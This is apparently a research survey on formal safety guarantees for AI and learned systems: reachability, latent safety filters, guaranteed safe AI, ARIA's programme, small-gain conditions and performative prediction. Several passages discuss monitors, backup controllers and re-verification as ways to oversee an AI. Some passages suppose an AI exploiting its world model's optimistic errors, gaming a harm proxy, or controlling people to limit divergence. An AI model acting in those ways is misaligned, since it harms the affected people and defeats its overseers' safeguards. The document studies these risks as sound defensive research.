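Reachability analysis computes the safe set, which consists of all starting states from which the controller can keep the system out of a forbidden set despite any model error within the assumed bounds. It treats the error as an opponent in a game, where the controller maximizes the system's distance from the forbidden set and the error minimizes it.

In Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, the model is

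dx/dt = f₁(x) + d₁(x) + (f₂(x) + d₂(x))u

where f₁ and f₂ are learned and d₁ and d₂ are the errors. The term d₂u depends on the command, like unmodeled dynamics at a plant's input, and this affects the best strategy. If d₂ is so uncertain that a command in either direction might make matters worse, the controller sends no command.

One method trains five neural networks on the same data, uses their average as the model, and allows for errors of up to three times the standard deviation of their predictions. In a simulation, a pendulum has to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. With 300 training samples, the computed safe set lies entirely inside the true one. A set computed from the average alone includes states from which the pendulum fails. A set computed with conformal error bounds is empty, because those bounds are the same for all states and the worst states determine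 their size. Treating the error as independent of the command also makes the safe set smaller than necessary.

The method also kept a small wheeled robot with a payload inside a rectangular area. Controllers based on the average model and on a textbook car model both let it leave. There were only a few runs, and those with the average model started from different points.

The proof guarantees safety if the true errors lie within the assumed bounds at every state. Disagreement between networks does not provide such a bound, because five networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not reflect the real errors and that the computation scales poorly to systems with many state variables. The pendulum has two state variables and the wheeled robot has four.

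### Safety filters that work from camera images

When a robot's only input is camera images, there may be no list of state variables. A latent world model is a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how the robot's next action will change that list. A safety filter built on this model checks each proposed action and replaces it with a safer one if the model predicts that the action would be unsafe.

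Such a filter is unreliable when the robot encounters something absent from the model's training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose model has no data on driving into a forbidden area. The model predicts that a car driving there will jump to a safe place. The paper's filter, UNISafe, therefore treats unfamiliar situations themselves as failures. It measures unfamiliarity by how much several predictors disagree, and avoids any action for which the disagreement exceeds a threshold.

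In their main simulation, a robot arm has to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without letting the top block fall off the bottom one. The table gives results over 1000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

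UNISafe halves the failure rate and has the most successes, but it overrides the robot's own controller 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the filter that accounts only for familiar failures. The cruder measure, which mixes unfamiliarity with ordinary randomness, gives slightly fewer failures but often leaves the task unfinished. In a test on a real arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter without a measure of unfamiliarity.

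Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, using only familiar data. This guarantees that the filter will rarely mistake a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one. A safety proof needs a limit on how often a dangerous unfamiliar situation passes as familiar, which data without unfamiliar cases can't provide. In the car simulation, the filter recognized 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% with a threshold 0.3 higher. Seo and colleagues state that they have no formal guarantee for the filter as a whole, and they assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions occur.

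Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, aim for a guarantee on the robot's whole path. Their method measures the latent model's prediction errors on held-out data and fits an ellipsoid of possible errors whose shape depends on the state and action. The planner then computes a tube around the planned path that contains every latent state these errors could lead to. The whole tube must lie both in the region where the model has data and in a latent safe set, which a separate network learned from labelled images.

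To keep the total risk below δ over T steps, Nath and colleagues allow each step a risk of δ/T. For a 5% risk over 20 steps, each ellipsoid has to cover 99.75% of errors, which takes at least 399 held-back transitions. With fewer, the formula gives an ellipsoid of infinite size.

Nath and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm with a limit on one joint's angle, an arm moving a cube below a height limit, and two arms handling a rope. They report safety rates of 100% for the two-joint arm and the rope, and 94.3% for the cube.

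The guarantee depends on the errors during operation being exchangeable with those in the held-back data. But the planner chooses the robot's actions and may steer it into situations that were rare in that data. Nath and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the tube in the familiar region and collecting data from random runs with varied starts and goals. Seo and colleagues reject exchangeability for individual transitions, because each one depends on everything that came before it, and calibrate on whole trajectories instead.

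Even if the assumption holds, the tube guarantees only that the latent state stays in the latent safe set. The network that learned this set determines whether it matches the physical rule, such as the height limit for the cube. Nath and colleagues calibrate that network on images of violations, which they generate in a simulator that already has the rule built in.

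## Could everything outside an AI system's world model be treated as bounded uncertainty?

A safety proof for an AI system can represent what the world model omits in at least three ways: as a disturbance of fixed size, as a set of allowed behaviours, or as an unknown system whose response is proportional to the AI's output. Current proposals rely mainly on sets of allowed behaviours. Only the third way leads to a small-gain condition, and it requires a value for the gain of the world's unmodeled response. Nobody has yet had to supply that value for a general AI system.

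### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of safety-critical AI systems should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that testing alone can't meet them. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But that estimate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, a change that in control terms is unmodeled dynamics.

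The proposed alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. The world model describes what could happen next, given the state of the world and the AI's action. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy, the rule by which the AI chooses its actions. This number could be the probability that nobody is harmed. The verifier calculates or bounds the number, ideally with a proof certificate that others can check.

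The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to include all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that matter to the specification, and to overapproximate them conservatively if feasible. Similarly, an uncertainty set in robust control must contain the true plant, and may also contain plants that cannot exist. But the words "if feasible" weaken the requirement on the world model. A robust-control proof does not cover a plant outside the set, however hard it was to make the set larger.

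### Covering what the model leaves out

A sound abstraction can simplify a model without losing the guarantee. It replaces the system's detailed states with coarser ones, and it must allow everything the detailed system can do. For example, a controller might halve an error each second, after which a push of at most 0.5 is added. The error is small if its size is at most 1, and medium if it is between 1 and 2. A small error will still be small a second later, while a medium one may become small or stay medium. These two rules form a sound abstraction, which proves that an error that starts small never becomes medium. If the push could reach 0.6, an error of 1 could grow to 1.1, and the abstraction would be unsound. The modeller therefore needs a bound on the omitted push before making the abstraction.

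In the most ambitious version of their proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues would verify that world models are sound abstractions of the laws of physics. The specification would also require the AI to keep the system within the domain where those laws are known to be accurate. They accept that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

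Human behaviour needs a different treatment, because an accurate model of it would be too complex to interpret and would itself amount to a general AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, without saying which are more likely. The verifier then has to prove that the specification holds for every combination of behaviours in these sets.

A car that travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² stops after 2 seconds and 10 metres. If pedestrians can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction, a pedestrian can cover 4 metres in that time. The car is safe if nobody is within 4 metres of the stretch of road it needs to stop. The proof doesn't depend on why people step into the road, so it also covers someone who does so because of the car. It doesn't cover someone running at 6 m/s. Including runners would triple the distance to 12 metres, and on many streets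 the car would have to drive very slowly.

Some unknowns can't be given a sensible probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI therefore lets a world model return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Suppose the daily probability of an accident is somewhere between 0.01% and 0.1%, and may vary within that range. A verifier that assumes 0.1% every day gets an upper bound of about 3% for a month.

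*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes building such sets into the modelling language itself. The mathematics comes partly from infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel in which a state of knowledge is a convex set of distributions, meaning that the set also contains every mixture of its members. The probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than 1, which allows for processes that never produce a result. Dalrymple's argument for sets is that some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure, so even a uniform distribution over them would be arbitrary.

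Participants in an early workshop of Dalrymple's programme noted that when a model combines probabilities with free choices, their order matters. Suppose an AI chooses between two routes by tossing a fair coin, and an opponent can block one route. The AI is blocked half the time if the opponent has to choose before the toss, but every time if the opponent can wait for the result. A model that assumes the opponent chooses first, when it can actually wait, would understate the risk by half. The modeller therefore has to know whether the omitted part of the world can observe the AI's action before responding.

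Dalrymple has also proposed using Knightian uncertainty to influence the AI's incentives. The AI would be penalized for making events diverge from the course they would have taken without it. On its own, this penalty might encourage the AI to control people to keep them on that course. But if the AI is very uncertain about human decisions, Dalrymple expects that it can best limit the largest possible divergence by not interfering with people at all.

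### What ARIA's programme kept and changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple's original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. The programme was to build modelling tools, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the result in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped success would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

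In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team to develop the necessary AI skills seemed less valuable because frontier models would soon have many of those skills anyway.

Nora Ammann has since taken over as programme director. The new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning to the tools. Ammann thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann has kept the core technical goals, which are models that can express both probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, specifications that limit the probability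 of harm relative to doing nothing, certificates that a simple program can check, and monitoring during operation.

The problem of omitted effects is easier at first for a firewall, which Dalrymple named as the leading candidate for a demonstration. The world model can be little more than a list of what an attacker can send, and the limits of that set are fairly clear. But omissions can still matter, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. In Rowhammer, the best-known attack of this type, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, an effect that a model of the software alone leaves out.

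Ammann also hopes to extend the tools to climate, epidemics and the economy, where the causes are uncertain, and expects that verification there may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still omit an important response, so checking consistency would not bound what the model leaves out.

### Three translations of the same omission

Grid balancing makes a convenient toy example. Suppose demand is 20 MW above schedule, and an AI system orders extra generation equal to half of the excess, while other plants cover the rest. With nothing omitted, it orders 10 MW in every round. The model leaves out battery owners, who start charging when extra generation makes power cheap. Their charging adds r to the excess demand, so the next order is

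u(n+1) = 0.5 × (20 + r(n))

An engineer could treat r as a disturbance that never exceeds a fixed size, say 20 MW, however much the AI orders. The engineer could then prove that the order never exceeds 20 MW. But if the owners charge at 1.9 times each order, the bound on r fails in the second round, when the AI orders 19.5 MW and the batteries draw 37 MW.

A set of allowed behaviours could be based on what the batteries' equipment can do. If the batteries can charge or discharge at no more than 300 MW in total, the order never exceeds 160 MW, whatever the owners do. This bound is much looser but much easier to defend. It would fail if cheap power led people to install more batteries.

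In this loop, a fixed limit on r works whether or not the owners react to the AI, because their reactions can only produce sequences of numbers within the limit, and the proof covers all of those. Whether they react matters when the AI randomizes, as in the coin example, and when nobody can give a fixed limit in advance.

With an uncertainty block, the engineer instead assumes that r is at most δ times the order. The modelled side has a gain of 0.5, so the small-gain condition is 0.5δ < 1, and the omitted response may have any gain below 2. The order then never exceeds 10/(1 − 0.5δ) MW. This bound is 20 MW at δ = 1 and 200 MW at δ = 1.9, compared with an order of 10 MW without batteries.

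| How the engineer treats the batteries | Assumption | Largest order |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance of fixed size | r never exceeds 20 MW | 20 MW |
| Set of allowed behaviours | r stays between −300 and 300 MW | 160 MW |
| Uncertainty block | r is at most 1.8 times the order | 100 MW |
| Uncertainty block | r is at most 2.1 times the order | no limit |

A specification usually requires more than stability. An omitted gain below 2 is enough for stability, but if the power lines can carry only 100 MW of extra generation, the gain has to be at most 1.8.

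Watching the loop for a short time would not reveal whether its gain is above or below the limit. After five rounds, the AI orders 45 MW if the true gain is 1.9 and 55 MW if it is 2.1. The orders level off at 200 MW in the first case but keep growing in the second until something outside the equation, such as battery capacity, stops them.

The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI has room for an uncertainty block. A world model returns a set of possibilities for each state and action, and nothing prevents that set from growing with the action. If the response can come late, the modeller can add a budget b to the state:

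b(n+1) = b(n) + δ²u(n)² − r(n)²

The budget starts at zero, and the model allows only responses that keep it nonnegative. At any time, the total energy of the responses is therefore at most δ² times the total energy of the orders so far, which is exactly a gain bound of δ. The batteries may hold back their response and release it later in a burst. The verifier could use the small-gain theorem to prove stability for all such responses, but someone still has to justify the value of δ.

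### Errors that build up over time

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a rule for a model that is sometimes wrong. If the specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99% after 10 steps and 37% after 1,000. Keeping it at 99% for 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001.

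The formula is valid if ε bounds the probability of an error at each step given that there has been none so far. If ε bounds only the overall probability of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability of no errors is 1 − nε, which is zero after 1,000 steps. Tests on past data may also give the wrong ε, because the AI's own plans affect which situations arise.

The rule counts every error as a possible disaster, however small. An alternative is to limit the size of the error and calculate how it accumulates. Suppose each step adds a new error of at most η and multiplies the existing error by a factor λ. After T steps the total is at most

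η(1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^(T−1))

| Factor per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Steps until the bound passes 100η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5η | 10η | never |
| 1 | 10η | 100η | just over 100 |
| 1.1 | 16η | 138,000η | 26 |

Improving the model extends the usable horizon much less when errors grow at each step. If η falls tenfold and the tolerance stays the same, the horizon rises from 100 steps to 1,000 when errors neither grow nor shrink, but only from 25 to 48 when they grow by 10% per step. Dalrymple's original criteria for applications allowed for this by excluding systems dominated by sensitivity to their initial conditions.

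The table assumes that the new error at each step has a fixed maximum size. If the model also omits a response proportional to the existing error, with a factor δ, the true factor per step can be as high as λ + δ. For λ = 0.9, an omitted response of 0.05 raises the final total from 10η to 20η. An omitted response of 0.2 makes the error grow by 10% per step, and the total after 100 steps becomes 138,000η. The errors stay bounded only if δ is below 0.1, which is again the small-gain condition, since the known part has a gain of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A per-step error bound therefore limits the total error over an unlimited horizon only if the modeller also knows that the omitted response is weak enough.

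Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before it may continue. This limits how far predictions can drift, because each new period can start from fresh measurements, but it doesn't undo what has already happened in the world. In the grid example with a gain of 2.1, the orders at the start of each new period would be larger than before, and a verifier whose model still lacked the batteries would approve the AI each time.

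They also recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a trustworthy backup system that takes over if the two disagree. In the grid example, the monitor could raise the alarm in the second round, when the model predicts an order of 10 MW but the AI needs to order about 20 MW. The backup must be safe despite the effect that the model omits. A backup that ordered a quarter of the excess instead of half would tolerate omitted gains up to 4. With a gain of 2.1, its orders would settle at about 11 MW, and other plants would have to cover more of the demand. Dalrymple's thesis also calls for a backup policy that gives up performance in exchange for guarantees in a wider range of situations.

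### Certified horizons for learned world models

Researchers have begun to calculate such horizons for learned world models. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) studies models with a built-in symmetry. For example, rotating both the scene and the robot's action rotates the prediction in the same way. If the real dynamics have the same symmetry, the model's error is identical in every rotated version of a situation. Checking a few basic symmetries is enough to cover all their combinations, and in one test, checking six covered all 64.

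The certificate ensures that the errors in these situations are equal but doesn't limit their size, so a model that predicts equally badly in every orientation can still pass.

When the symmetry is only approximate, Wang bounds how far the errors in two symmetric situations can drift apart. As in the table above, the bound levels off where the dynamics contract, grows in proportion to time where they are neutral, and grows exponentially where they expand. Wang also constructs a case in which the exponential growth occurs, so the general bound for expanding dynamics cannot be improved.

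The practical test used Lorenz-96, a standard chaotic system, with 40 variables. A network with the right symmetry learned the system's growth rates almost exactly, while an ordinary network trained on the same data overestimated the fastest one about 3.4-fold. Wang used these rates to decide when a forecaster with a limited number of measurements should take each one. With the accurate rates, the forecast error exceeded the tolerance in 10% of steps in the median run. With the inflated rates, the forecaster measured too often at first, ran out of measurements, and exceeded the tolerance in 63% of steps.

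Underestimating growth is more dangerous for a safety proof than overestimating it, which wastes measurements. A model that leaves out a response also leaves out its contribution to growth. In the example above, a learned model with a factor of 0.9 would imply an unlimited horizon although the true factor was 1.1. Wang proves that the learned growth rate is close to the true one over a finite horizon if the model's derivatives are close to the real ones, an assumption that rules out a large omitted response. The proof also assumes that the fastest growth rate is well separated from the rest, which Wang does not verify for the learned models. In a simulated pushing task with nearly neutral dynamics, the locally measured rates gave almost no information about how errors actually grew.

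A companion paper, *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (Wang, 2026), describes its certificate as a conservative audit over a distribution of situations, not a guarantee about every state the system could reach. Using the certificate to space a planner's intermediate goals has not yet shown a confirmed benefit.

### The case for control theory in alignment

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment. Perrier sees much alignment research as observations about particular models, which are hard to generalize or compare. Control theory offers a common language and methods designed for unmodeled dynamics and unforeseen inputs. Perrier divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from physical hardware through training and behaviour to society, and proposes that each layer come with guarantees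 that the next can build on. These could be probabilistic bounds, sets of reachable states, or gains from input to output. A small-gain theorem for networks needs such gains, but Perrier doesn't estimate any for a real AI system.

The worked example has two layers. Training changes a model's weights by a controlled update plus random noise, and a behaviour score, such as a measure of toxicity, is a weighted sum of the weights plus more noise. Perrier solves this as an LQG problem, with a Kalman filter that estimates the weights from the score. The solution is optimal for the stated equations, but Doyle's counterexample showed that an LQG controller can have almost no margin for errors in its model. If a real model's score responded to an update differently from the weighted sum, Perrier's calculation would not show the difference. An H-infinity or μ analysis of the same two layers would fit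 Perrier's argument better, though it would need a weighting function to bound that error.

Perrier answers the objection that modern AI is too complex for control theory by pointing out that robust and stochastic control were developed for uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still yield useful safety bounds. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks control theory needs a complete model, but it leaves open who would bound what an approximate model omits and how they would do it.

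None of the proposals discussed here works out a small-gain certificate for a general AI system in deployment. Dalrymple's examples of useful certificates include barrier functions and contraction metrics, which are used to prove that nearby trajectories converge. Ammann's examples include barrier and Lyapunov functions. Neither list includes a gain bound on the omitted part of the world. To produce a small-gain certificate, a developer would have to choose how to measure the size of the AI's outputs and of the world's responses, bound the gain of the modelled side, and justify a limit on how strongly everything else can respond.

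## Which conditions fail when the environment contains people, markets and other AI systems?

The small-gain theorem requires the omitted part of the world to be stable on its own and to have limited gain. The limit must hold for the outputs the AI actually produces, and the diagram must include every channel through which the AI and the world affect each other. For a safety proof, bounded effects must also be harmless, and the bound must leave the AI able to do something useful. An engineer can often check these conditions for a motor or a wing. Any of them can fail when the environment contains people, markets and other AI systems, and most known repairs help with only one or two.

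### A social response with a stated gain

The conditions come closest to holding when companies retrain predictive models. If a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default, it charges more interest, and the higher interest makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative because they influence the outcomes they predict. When the bank retrains its model on new data, customers respond to the new model, and the data change again. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that result from its use produces the same model.

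Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε describes the population. If the parameters of two models differ by a distance d, the data they give rise to differ by at most εd, measured by how far the data points have to move on average to turn one data set into the other. The other two numbers describe the loss function that the bank minimizes. Its gradient changes by at most β times any change in the data, and its curvature is at least γ. A shift of εd in the data therefore changes the gradient by at most βεd, which moves the best model by at most βεd/γ. One round of retraining turns a difference of d between two models into a difference of at most

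(εβ/γ) d

If ε is below γ/β, the difference shrinks every round, and retraining converges to a single stable model. If ε is at or above γ/β, retraining can fail to converge.

Suppose a shop publishes a forecast x of the demand for a scarce product, and customers who read it start hoarding, so that actual demand is 10 + εx. With squared error, β/γ is 1, and retraining sets each forecast to the last observed demand. For ε = 0.5, the forecasts start at 10, 15 and 17.5 and converge to 20. For ε = 1.1, they start at 10, 21, 33 and 46 and keep growing.

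Convergence requires the product of the population's gain, ε, and the learner's gain, β/γ, to be below one. This looks just like the small-gain condition, though the likeness is an interpretation. Perdomo and colleagues use Banach's fixed-point theorem, and their gains compare two models instead of measuring the size of one signal. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) comes closer to the language of control by describing retraining as a feedback loop that shrinks differences.

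The limit is also sharp. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) defines ρ = εβ/γ and notes that the number of retraining rounds grows roughly as 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = 0.99 takes about ten times as many rounds as ρ = 0.9. The paper proves that just above ρ = 1, finding a nearly stable model by any method is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and a linear response.

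Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on data about 18,357 borrowers. Simulated loan applicants changed three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy. The sensitivity ε came from an assumption about how hard these features are to change. The experiment therefore has a specified gain for the social response, but nobody measured how real applicants behave.

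### Finite gain

The first difficulty with a general AI system is choosing a measure of size for its output. Suppose an AI posts the message "The bank is insolvent" and depositors withdraw a billion euros. The message is 21 characters long, so the gain is about 48 million euros per character. A bound large enough to allow for this would also allow any routine email to cause billions of euros in losses. Measuring each message by the size of its effect would make the gain 1 by definition, but someone would then have to predict that effect before the AI sends the message, which the gain bound was supposed to make unnecessary.

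Gains also become infinite when people act on thresholds. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff, so two nearly identical models can lead to quite different outcomes.

In an extreme version, students get help only if their predicted chance of graduating is at most 50%, everyone who gets help graduates, and everyone else fails. A model that predicts 0 gets them all help, so they all graduate. The retrained model then predicts 1, so nobody gets help and everyone fails. With repeated retraining, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

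Farina and Perdomo's repair needs no limit on the response. The learner uses a no-regret algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, and then picks at random among the successive models. They prove that this mixture becomes stable however people respond, even when the response depends on every model deployed so far. In the school example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest gives predictions of 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5. Each deployment affects people, so the number of deployments needed also matters. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) addresses this question.

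However, stability here means only that no other model would have had a lower loss on the data. In the school example, half the models in the mixture get students help and the other half don't, so half the students fail. A model that always predicted 0.5 would have about the same error and get every student help, but it isn't stable, because retraining on the resulting data would produce a model that predicts 1.

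Sometimes a proof can replace the gain bound with a fixed limit on the effect, and treat the effect as a disturbance of bounded size. For example, depositors can't withdraw more than they have, and a graduation rate can't exceed 100%. This bounds the damage, but the bound may still allow the loss of the whole bank.

### Stability without the AI

A rumour that an AI posts about a bank may double its audience every hour, even if the AI never posts again. After 5 hours it has reached 32 times as many people as at the start, and after 24 hours it would have reached about 17 million times as many, if there were enough people to hear it. The response keeps growing however small the initial input, so the system has no finite gain over an unlimited time and the small-gain theorem does not apply to it.

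Models of social feedback often assume that a population would be stable without the algorithm, or that its response doesn't depend on its history. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) models users' opinions as depending on their friends, their own initial views and a recommender system. It assumes that opinions on one topic affect those on another in a way that ensures opinions settle when the recommender is inactive. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times gives the same data, but a population that had lived through a bank run in between would probably behave differently. *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) allows for some memory by studying linear systems whose dynamics depend on the controller's policy, so the effects of a decision carry over to later times.

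Other AI systems can be easier to bound than people, at least when their rules are simple and known. Suppose one seller's program always prices a book at 0.998 times a competitor's price, and the competitor's program prices it at 1.27 times the first seller's price. Neither program behaves oddly by itself, but the loop gain is about 1.27, and a 20-dollar book costs more than a million dollars after 46 rounds. This pair would correctly fail the small-gain test.

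*Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026) gives a test for larger groups of AI agents. Each agent returns to its normal behaviour at a rate α when left alone, and the agents influence each other with a strength c. The group is stable if

c < α/|λ|

where λ is the most negative eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the matrix of influences. For two agents that reinforce each other equally, |λ| is 1 and the limit is exact. If the first agent influences the second but not the other way round, there is no loop, and no value of c can destabilize the pair. The test still sets a limit of 2α, so it is conservative. It also takes for granted that every agent settles down when left alone. *Small-Gain Nash* (2025) certifies in a similar way that agents learning to play a game against each other will converge, but only in the region where its bounds on their behaviour hold.

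Control engineers handle an unstable mode by including it in the nominal model, where the controller can act on it. An AI developer could model how rumours spread, but few developers could stop one. Institutions can sometimes control an instability. For example, a stock exchange that suspends trading after a sharp fall may make the market stable enough for a gain bound to exist. A developer can also limit the guarantee to a short period, since even a rumour that doubles every hour has a finite gain over five hours, but something must still stop the growth when the period ends.

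### Inputs chosen by an optimizer

A true worst-case bound covers every possible input, so no optimizer can find an input that violates it, but a bound estimated from data describes only the inputs in the sample. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) warns that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes a world model predicts too optimistically.

Suppose an AI planner compares 1,000 plans that are equally good. Its world model overestimates each plan's value by an independent random amount, which stays below a tested limit for 99% of plans. If the planner picks a plan at random, the error exceeds the limit 1% of the time. If it picks the plan with the highest predicted value, it also picks the one with the largest overestimate, and the error exceeds the limit more than 99.99% of the time. The 99% figure is still correct across all plans, but it can't be used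 to bound the error for the plan the AI will carry out.

Specifications have the same weakness. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a measurable proxy for harm may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it once an AI optimizes for the proxy, an instance of Goodhart's law. They therefore want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. They also advise developers to assume that conditions will shift after deployment, because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations.

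Weaker optimization helps in the example above. A planner that chooses at random among the better half of the plans exceeds the error limit at most about 2% of the time. However, it gives a worse plan whenever the plans really differ in value. A developer would also need to know that the AI chooses at random as instructed.

### Channels that nobody listed

In the grid example, an AI ordered extra power equal to half the excess demand, while battery owners drew up to 1.8 times each order. The loop gain was 0.9, so the orders stayed bounded. Suppose the operators come to trust the AI after some quiet months and let it order 0.6 of the excess. The loop gain rises to 1.08, and the orders can grow without limit, even though the battery owners stay within their bound. The AI's behaviour affects the operators' trust, which changes the part of the loop the engineer thought was fixed. A larger bound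 on the batteries would not represent this, because the diagram has no block for the operators.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) warns that it may be impossible even to define all the features of the environment that a model has to include. In a purely software environment, for example, a program can meet its complete specification and still trigger an unknown bug in another company's database with an ordinary series of requests. Wang and colleagues' survey points out that some learned world models predict only what matters for the task's reward, so they can omit facts that matter for safety.

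Leaving Δ unstructured, as in the small-gain test, allows for any unknown connection between the listed signals, but not for signals missing from the list. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model need not be complete, since the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the AI operates. This makes the task smaller, but deciding which effects are relevant already requires some knowledge of how the world responds. Physically removing channels is more dependable, because it leaves few connections to list.

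### Bounded effects that do harm

The biased coin example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper shows how a stable loop can leave people worse off. In a lending version of it, two groups of borrowers repay 70% and 30% of the time when nobody predicts anything. Suppose each prediction moves a group's repayment rate by a quarter of the prediction's distance from 50%, upward if the prediction is above 50% and downward if it is below. Retraining converges to predictions of about 77% and 23%, which are exactly right because the predictions have changed the repayment rates to match. The second group now repays less often than it did without predictions.

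A model that predicts 90% and 10% has even lower error. The true rates become 80% and 20%, so each prediction is off by ten percentage points, but outcomes are easier to predict when their rates are more extreme, and this lowers the error by more than the ten-point miss raises it. An optimizer that accounted for its own influence would choose this model and push the groups further apart.

Irreversible harm is a more serious problem. The energy norm gives the same size, 10, to a signal of 1 that lasts 100 seconds and a signal of 100 that lasts a hundredth of a second. If a level of 50 kills someone, a bound on the energy does not rule that out. Similarly, a bank that loses a third of its deposits in the morning may close before evening, even if the deposits would have returned by then. Wang and colleagues' small-gain theorem for safety addresses this by bounding the worst violation of each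 safety requirement, but it applies only to harms that someone has expressed as a mathematical function.

*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) argues from information theory that a complete specification of harm is impossible wherever harm is defined outside the specification. For example, a recipe with peanuts is harmless to most readers but dangerous to some, and a rule based only on the recipe can't account for which readers it will reach.

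Such a rule can still ban peanuts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest conservative specifications of this kind, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Young's argument rules out a specification that classifies every case correctly, but a safety proof needs only one that never approves a harmful case. Such a specification is still hard to write for vague harms such as manipulation or loss of trust, and one strict enough to be safe may forbid most of what makes the AI useful.

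### A bound that permits some action

The safest option on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models is to use none and require the specification to hold in every possible world. This works for statements about the AI's output, such as that a program never prints a password, but not for statements about consequences. Any given message leads to disaster in some conceivable world, so such a proof could only certify a policy that sends no messages.

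Even modest bounds can be stricter than necessary. In the lending simulation, Perdomo and colleagues also tried a slower form of retraining that takes one small step per round. It converged when applicants responded weakly, although every sensitivity they tested was too high for their theorem to apply. A regulator who required the theorem's guarantee would therefore have rejected loops that converged.

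The learner can instead lower its own gain, usually through regularization, which penalizes large predictions. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. Suppose the shop's customers respond with ε = 2, so demand is 10 + 2x, where x is the forecast. If a penalty reduces each forecast to a quarter of the last observed demand, the loop gain falls to 0.5 and the forecast settles at 5, while actual demand is 20. The loop is stable because the shop responds only weakly to the demand it observes, but this also makes its forecast too low to be useful.

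In physical engineering, it is often possible to find a bound on the unmodeled dynamics that is large enough to be true and small enough to be useful. Nobody has shown that such a bound exists for the open-ended use of AI among people. It is more likely to exist for narrow tasks, where the developer controls what the AI can affect.

### The dispute over guarantees about the real world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means identifying specific dangers and asking why each would or would not be a problem.

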